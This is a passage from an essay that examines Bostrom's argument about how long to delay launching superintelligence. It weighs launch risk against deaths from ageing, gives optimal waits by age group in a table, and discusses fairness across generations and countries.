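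DaystarEld is right about the omission, and rough numbers can fill it. Suppose ordinary medicine has a probability s of reaching longevity escape velocity in time for everyone now alive, and that they would then live as long as they would with superintelligence. Average remaining life without superintelligence becomes 40 × (1 − s) + 1,400 × s years. If s is 1 or 2%, that is 54 or 67 years, and the cutoff for launching now instead of never is 96 or 95%. If s is 10%, the cutoff is 87%. At de Grey's even odds, it is 49%. These calculations overstate the benefit of ordinary medicine, since many of today's old people would die before the treatments arrived.

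A decision about timing should also account for the option to wait and see. In the example with a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 0.7 years if the death rate stays at 2.5%. Suppose people could instead hold off for five years to see whether medicine lowers the death rate by 90%. If it did, they would keep waiting until the risk was below 2%, and if it didn't, they would launch at once. Under Bostrom's assumptions, holding off is worthwhile only if the chance of that breakthrough is above about 31%.

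The evidence on ageing research doesn't support a probability nearly that high. Even the chance of a three-year gain in life expectancy within 20 years seems to be around 5%. Adding realistic odds of a breakthrough therefore wouldn't change Bostrom's advice about short waits much, though using the actual death rate would. The odds matter more for a pause of several decades.

### Why the answer differs by age

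All these averages leave out large differences between people. Bostrom bases his death rate after superintelligence on healthy people in their early twenties, so people of that age in rich countries already have a death rate that low. They would gain protection from ageing later in life, but they lose very little by waiting for it.

The next table applies Bostrom's timing rule to people of different ages. It uses American death rates for 2024, except for the youngest group, and assumes that each person's rate rises by 9.3% a year as they age. For people in their early twenties, the rate stays at 0.07% for the first ten years, because young adults die mostly of causes unrelated to ageing. The table again assumes that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

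| Age today | Yearly death rate today | Recalculated best wait if the risk is 20% | Recalculated best wait if the risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early twenties | 0.07% | 24 years | 28 years |
| Early fifties | 0.46% | 8.5 years | 13 years |
| Early sixties | 1.0% | 4.7 years | 9.6 years |
| Early seventies | 2.2% | 1 year | 6.1 years |
| Early eighties | 6.0% | None | 2 years |
| Early nineties | 18.8% | None | None |

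People in their early eighties should favour an immediate launch at any risk up to 36%, and people in their early nineties at any risk up to 64%. The figures for the youngest group are the least certain because they depend on when the death rate starts to rise. If it rose from the beginning, the best waiting times would be about 18 and 23 years instead of 24 and 28. Even then, people in their early twenties should want to wait about two decades, because their death rate would stay low for most of that time.

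Ordinary medical progress also changes the best wait most for the young. If the risk is 20%, fast progress lengthens the best wait by about three years for someone in their early twenties and by one year for someone in their early fifties. For someone in their early seventies it adds about a month, because too little progress can happen before the launch. A treatment for ageing that arrived in 30 years would widen the gap further, because most people now in their twenties would live to use it and almost nobody now in their eighties would.

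A policy for everyone has to weigh the interests of the young against those of the old. The prospect of a breakthrough without AI could make waiting more attractive to the young. But Bostrom points out that if such a breakthrough is coming, the people who will die before it become much worse off compared with everyone else. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off would then have more reason to launch early for their sake, which could strengthen the claims of the old.

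Bostrom also considers the view that a life is more or less complete at about 70, so that further years add little. On that view, the young would lose far more than the old from a failed launch, and the best launch date would be significantly later. He rejects the view, partly because people tend to judge old age by the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80 in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a year of remaining life in exchange for excellent health.

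Bostrom notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger, because their death rates at each age are so much higher. He takes this as another reason for haste if policy favours the worst-off. Ordinary medicine weakens that reason somewhat, since poor countries have the most to gain from existing treatments.

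The people who decide when to launch advanced AI may have different interests from those for whom delay is most dangerous. Bostrom worries that if decision-makers are usually neither very old nor very sick, each new group could prefer to wait a few more decades, and the launch might never come. He thinks competition between developers would probably prevent this, but that a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion might keep postponing the launch.
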